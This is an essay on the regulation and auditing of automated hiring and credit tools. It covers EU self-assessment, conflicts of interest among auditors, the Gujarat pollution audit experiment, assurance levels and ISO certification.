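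The British regulator was the quickest to report faults, probably because it asked suppliers for little that they would refuse to give. Its audits were voluntary, so they are likely to understate the problem, since a supplier with something to hide can decline to take part. A regulator that uses compulsory powers can investigate companies that wouldn't volunteer and can name them, as the Massachusetts Attorney General did with the student lender Earnest, but it will usually examine far fewer companies.

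Compulsory testing is the only one of these approaches that could show how common large gaps are, because companies would have to report even if nobody suspected them. Given the slow progress in Colorado, regulators could start with something simpler than a full test of every model. They could require companies to report how many people in each group applied and how many passed, and leave the arguments about adjustments until they have the figures.

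In November 2026, the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, chose automated decisions in recruitment for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action. The authorities that join will examine how employers respect applicants' right not to be subject to fully automated decisions and their related right of access to information. They could also ask employers how many women and men applied and how many of each the software rejected.

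## Does an independent auditor make the result more reliable?

New York City requires an independent auditor, but some employers still published audits of random numbers. The EU decided not to require one for hiring and credit systems. Both choices depend on assumptions about how outside auditors behave. The best test of those assumptions is a study of polluting factories in India.

### Why the EU chose self-assessment

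A vendor's engineers know which records they trained their tool on, where it has failed before and which tests are worth running. An outside assessor may need weeks to learn this. The engineers can also fix a fault the day they find it, whereas the assessor often arrives after the design is finished.

In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission argued that internal checks combined with "strong ex-post enforcement" could work for these systems. It reasoned that regulation was at an early stage, the sector was changing quickly and "expertise for auditing is only now being accumulated" (quoted in ICCL's *Flaws in ex-post enforcement in the AI Act*). If the law had required outside assessment before there were enough competent assessors, vendors would have had to wait or buy certificates from people who didn't understand their products.

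Outside assessment also costs money. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) is the price list of a British certification company that was seeking to become a notified body. The Act offers this outside route only for biometric systems, but the fees give an idea of what hiring and credit vendors might pay if the Commission extended it to them. BSI charges €6,535 for an application, €2,390 a day to assess the quality management system, and €4,356 a day, for at least three days, to assess the documentation, data and models. An annual fee starts at €2,720. After BSI's 15% discount for small firms, a small vendor with one office would pay about €27,000 if the quality management assessment took four days and the other assessment took three, or about €53,000 if the other assessment took ten.

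Critics of the Act have used a much larger figure, an expert's estimate of up to €400,000 for a company that has to build a quality management system from scratch. Tech Monitor reports that the estimate, which was based on medical devices, is disputed, and that an EU official called this a "truly exceptional case". A provider needs a quality management system under either route, so this cost is a poor argument for self-assessment.

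### What the critics said

A provider that assesses its own system profits from a favourable result, which can bias its choices even if it doesn't cheat. A team that has spent two years on a screening tool and has to choose between two defensible measures of fairness will easily find reasons to prefer the one its tool passes.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) also doubted that enforcement would be strong enough to make up for weak checks beforehand. Under EU law, the authorities decide what to investigate and when, so a vendor can't be sure that anyone will read its file. ICCL points out that the Commission itself expected enforcement to be challenging. In a letter about the proposal, ICCL (2022) also questioned whether product liability was the right framework for protecting fundamental rights.

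New York's experience supports the doubts about enforcement. The city's agency had access to the published audits but found only one problem, where the state's auditors found at least 17. The Commission's point about expertise was reasonable in 2021 but is weaker now that firms sell bias audits. Still, the quality of New York's published audits suggests that the number of auditors has grown faster than their skill.

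### How a client can shape an outside audit

A client that chooses its auditor can look for a lenient one, a practice accountants call opinion shopping. Lam and colleagues write that almost nothing stops algorithm auditors from making their audits as easy to pass as possible to win business. New York's rule excludes auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, but an auditor with a stricter standard of independence may lose clients to one without it. Lam and colleagues know this market because their firm has sold audits under the New York law since 2022. They would also benefit from rules that drove out cheaper competitors, but their description fits what researchers found in the published reports.

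The client usually supplies the data too. Suppose a tool selected 100 of 200 applicants from one group and 21 of 60 from another, which gives an impact ratio of 0.70. If the employer's file leaves out ten rejected people from the second group, perhaps because someone classed their applications as incomplete, the auditor sees 21 of 50 and reports 0.84. The arithmetic is correct, and a second auditor using the same file would get the same answer.

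The contract can narrow the audit further. An employer might have its scoring model audited but not the screening questions that reject most applicants before the model scores them. Lam and colleagues add that most auditors don't publish their results or methods, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients. An employer could therefore commission audits of three different years' records and publish only the most favorable result, which would usually make the tool look fairer than it is.

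Similar conflicts arise wherever the subject of a report pays for it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a comparison of two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

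### An experiment with 473 factories

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when the client no longer chooses or pays the auditor. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

This system already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified audit teams and re-examined them every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for filing false reports. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors had evidently skipped some of the measurements.

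The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits. They left 240 under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which ran for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks and without warning.
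- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also had engineers recheck some plants under the old system to measure how truthful its auditors were. Only 56% of the engineers' readings were within the legal limits, but the share in the auditors' reports was 29 percentage points higher. The false figures tended to be just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

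Under the new system, that gap of 29 points shrank by 23, or about 80%, so some false reporting continued. The improvement did not come only from hiring better auditors, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the researchers had assigned and paid them.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The rise was small because mainly the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. They had the most reason to do so, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the study, it had disconnected water or electricity at about one plant in ten.

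The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because every plant under that system got all of its parts. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Tentative evidence suggests that the repeat checks helped too. Under the old system, where plants still chose and paid their auditors, audit firms became more accurate after engineers had rechecked one of their clients.

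### What carries over to AI?

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. But AI auditors face much the same conflict of interest, and in Gujarat, certification and limits on how long an auditor could work for the same company had not prevented false reports. A lawmaker who proposes only those two safeguards for AI audits should explain why they would work better for AI than they did in Gujarat.

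Repeat checks are harder to copy in AI audits. In Gujarat, a second engineer could take a reading at the same outlet with the same kind of instrument and compare it with a legal limit. Auditors have no agreed way to measure an impact ratio. Two honest auditors can disagree about who counts as an applicant, which groups to compare and where to set the cut-off, and the vendor may have replaced the model before the second audit.

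An authority could remove much of this difficulty by fixing the definitions in advance and requiring vendors to keep a working copy of each audited version. It could then check an audit's results by resubmitting a stored set of test applications and comparing the scores, or by recalculating selection rates from the original logs. It must get those logs from the system that produced them, because the file the client prepared for the auditor would still be missing the ten rejected applicants.

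Rechecking one audit in five at random would seriously deter auditors from slanting their reports. An auditor who had slanted five reports would have a 67% chance of having at least one rechecked.

A second measurement can't show whether an auditor's judgment was right, such as a finding that a vendor had adequate reasons for accepting a gap of 20 percentage points between groups. An authority could instead send the same file to two auditors who don't know each other's conclusions. A single disagreement might only mean that the standard is vague, but an auditor who was the more lenient one in 25 of 30 cases would stand out.

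New York's law sets no minimum ratio, so it lacks the threat of penalties for bad results that made accurate reports matter in Gujarat. Better auditors would give applicants and regulators more information, but employers would have less reason to change their tools than the dirtiest factories had to cut their emissions.

### What an auditor's opinion means

Financial auditors have more precise terms than most AI auditors for stating how sure they are. They give an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of *material* misstatement, meaning errors large enough to affect a reader's decisions. Under "reasonable assurance", the auditor gathers enough evidence to state that the accounts are free of such errors, but doesn't guarantee it. Under "limited assurance", the auditor does less work, mostly asking questions and looking for anything unusual, and states only that she found nothing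 to suggest a problem.

An auditor giving reasonable assurance on a screening tool's published ratio of 0.84 might match applicants' confirmation emails to the log and recalculate the ratio. An auditor giving limited assurance might read the vendor's test report and interview the staff who wrote it. Both might describe the result as "independently audited", but the first audit gives a buyer more reason to rely on the ratio.

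Materiality is harder to judge for an impact ratio than for a company's profits. An error that moves the ratio from 0.90 to 0.88 would change few readers' minds, but one that moves it from 0.81 to 0.79 might change many, because many readers check whether the ratio is at least 0.8.

Financial auditors can choose between four opinions. An unqualified opinion means that the accounts are sound, a qualified one that they are sound apart from a stated problem, and an adverse one that they are seriously wrong. If the auditor lacks enough evidence, she issues a disclaimer of opinion and explains why. The New York auditor who announced that tools had "passed" despite lacking demographic data for nearly everyone should have issued a disclaimer. New York's law doesn't require an opinion. Lam and colleagues point to an exception in the EU, where auditors of very large online platforms must conclude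 "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

Lam and colleagues adapt the financial auditing model in what they call a criterion audit. Trained and accredited auditors judge a system against public criteria derived from a law or standard. The client submits evidence, and the auditor verifies it, for example by examining communication records or watching staff repeat a calculation. The auditor then publishes whether the system met each criterion, an overall opinion, and the level of assurance.

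Their criteria for New York require more than the law does. Besides calculating impact ratios, the client must have assessed the tool's risks and must have someone responsible for bias with enough influence to change the product. Auditors are meant to use what they learn from one part when reviewing another. For example, if the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor reviewing the ratios should ask whether the client counted the right outcome. But the main criteria require the client to disclose its ratios, not to reach a minimum, so a tool with a large gap between groups could still meet them.

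### What ISO certification attests to

Vendors increasingly offer buyers a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. DQS, a certification company, describes the process as a two-stage audit followed by periodic surveillance. Like certification against EN 18286, the certificate covers how the vendor organises its AI work, not how a particular tool performs. BSI, which sells the certification, acknowledges that the standard "does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation". Certifying an AI product requires a separate scheme, according to ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, which ISO published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025).

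The rules for certifiers address some conflicts of interest. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, from ISO (2025), forbids certifiers from advising their certification clients on managing AI, data protection, information security or risk. It also forbids them from carrying out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". The audit team as a whole must understand AI, the relevant law and the client's industry.

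These rules prevent a certifier from assessing its own work, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier. The draft also requires certifiers to have insurance or an equivalent, which it says "is not product liability". This covers losses from organisational failures to follow ISO/IEC 42001, so an applicant wrongly rejected by a certified vendor's tool probably could not claim on it.

### Matching the reform to the fault

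Proposals to improve AI audits are often presented as a package, but each deals with a different fault.

| Fault | Reform | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor lacks skill | Accreditation | Skilled auditors may still please their clients |
| The client picks a lenient auditor | An authority assigns auditors and pays them from a common fund | The client may supply incomplete data |
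| The client hides a bad report | A public register of all audits | The reports in it may be wrong |
| The auditor loses nothing by being careless | Liability for false assurance | Auditors may word their opinions so cautiously that they mean little |
| The auditor or client misreports the figures | Repeat checks by a regulator | Judgments are hard to recheck |

Accreditation is the easiest reform to adopt because ISO/IEC 42006 can already serve as a basis for it, at least for certifiers of management systems. Financial auditing goes further, because public bodies oversee the auditors. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them.

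Assigning auditors addresses the cause of the conflict of interest, but it costs more. Gujarat's flat fee was nearly twice the average price under the old system, not counting the repeat checks. The experiment also drew on research funding, so a permanent scheme would need a levy on vendors or employers. The authority that assigns auditors has to know which can test a credit model and which only know hiring tools. It also has to set a fee that covers the work, because underpaid auditors will skimp regardless of who hires them.

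A court can't easily hold an auditor liable for negligence when there is no agreed standard for a competent bias audit. Until there is one, the threat of lawsuits may simply encourage auditors to rely on the client's figures and disclaim responsibility for them.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform reinforce one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency helps an auditor win business even when someone rechecks the readings. A plant can also bribe an auditor assigned by a regulator if nobody rechecks the readings. For AI, a regulator could sensibly start with a register and random repeat checks, since neither requires it to run the whole market. It could begin assigning auditors if the checks showed that those chosen by clients often misreport, and it could publish each audit firm's error rate to give careful buyers a reason to prefer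 accurate auditors.

Changing the rules for auditors does little about companies that never hire one. In the Gujarat experiment, about 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, although the penalty could be closure, and the new system did not clearly change that share. Some of these plants may not have been required to submit one, but a regulator can find out only by asking the companies missing from its register.
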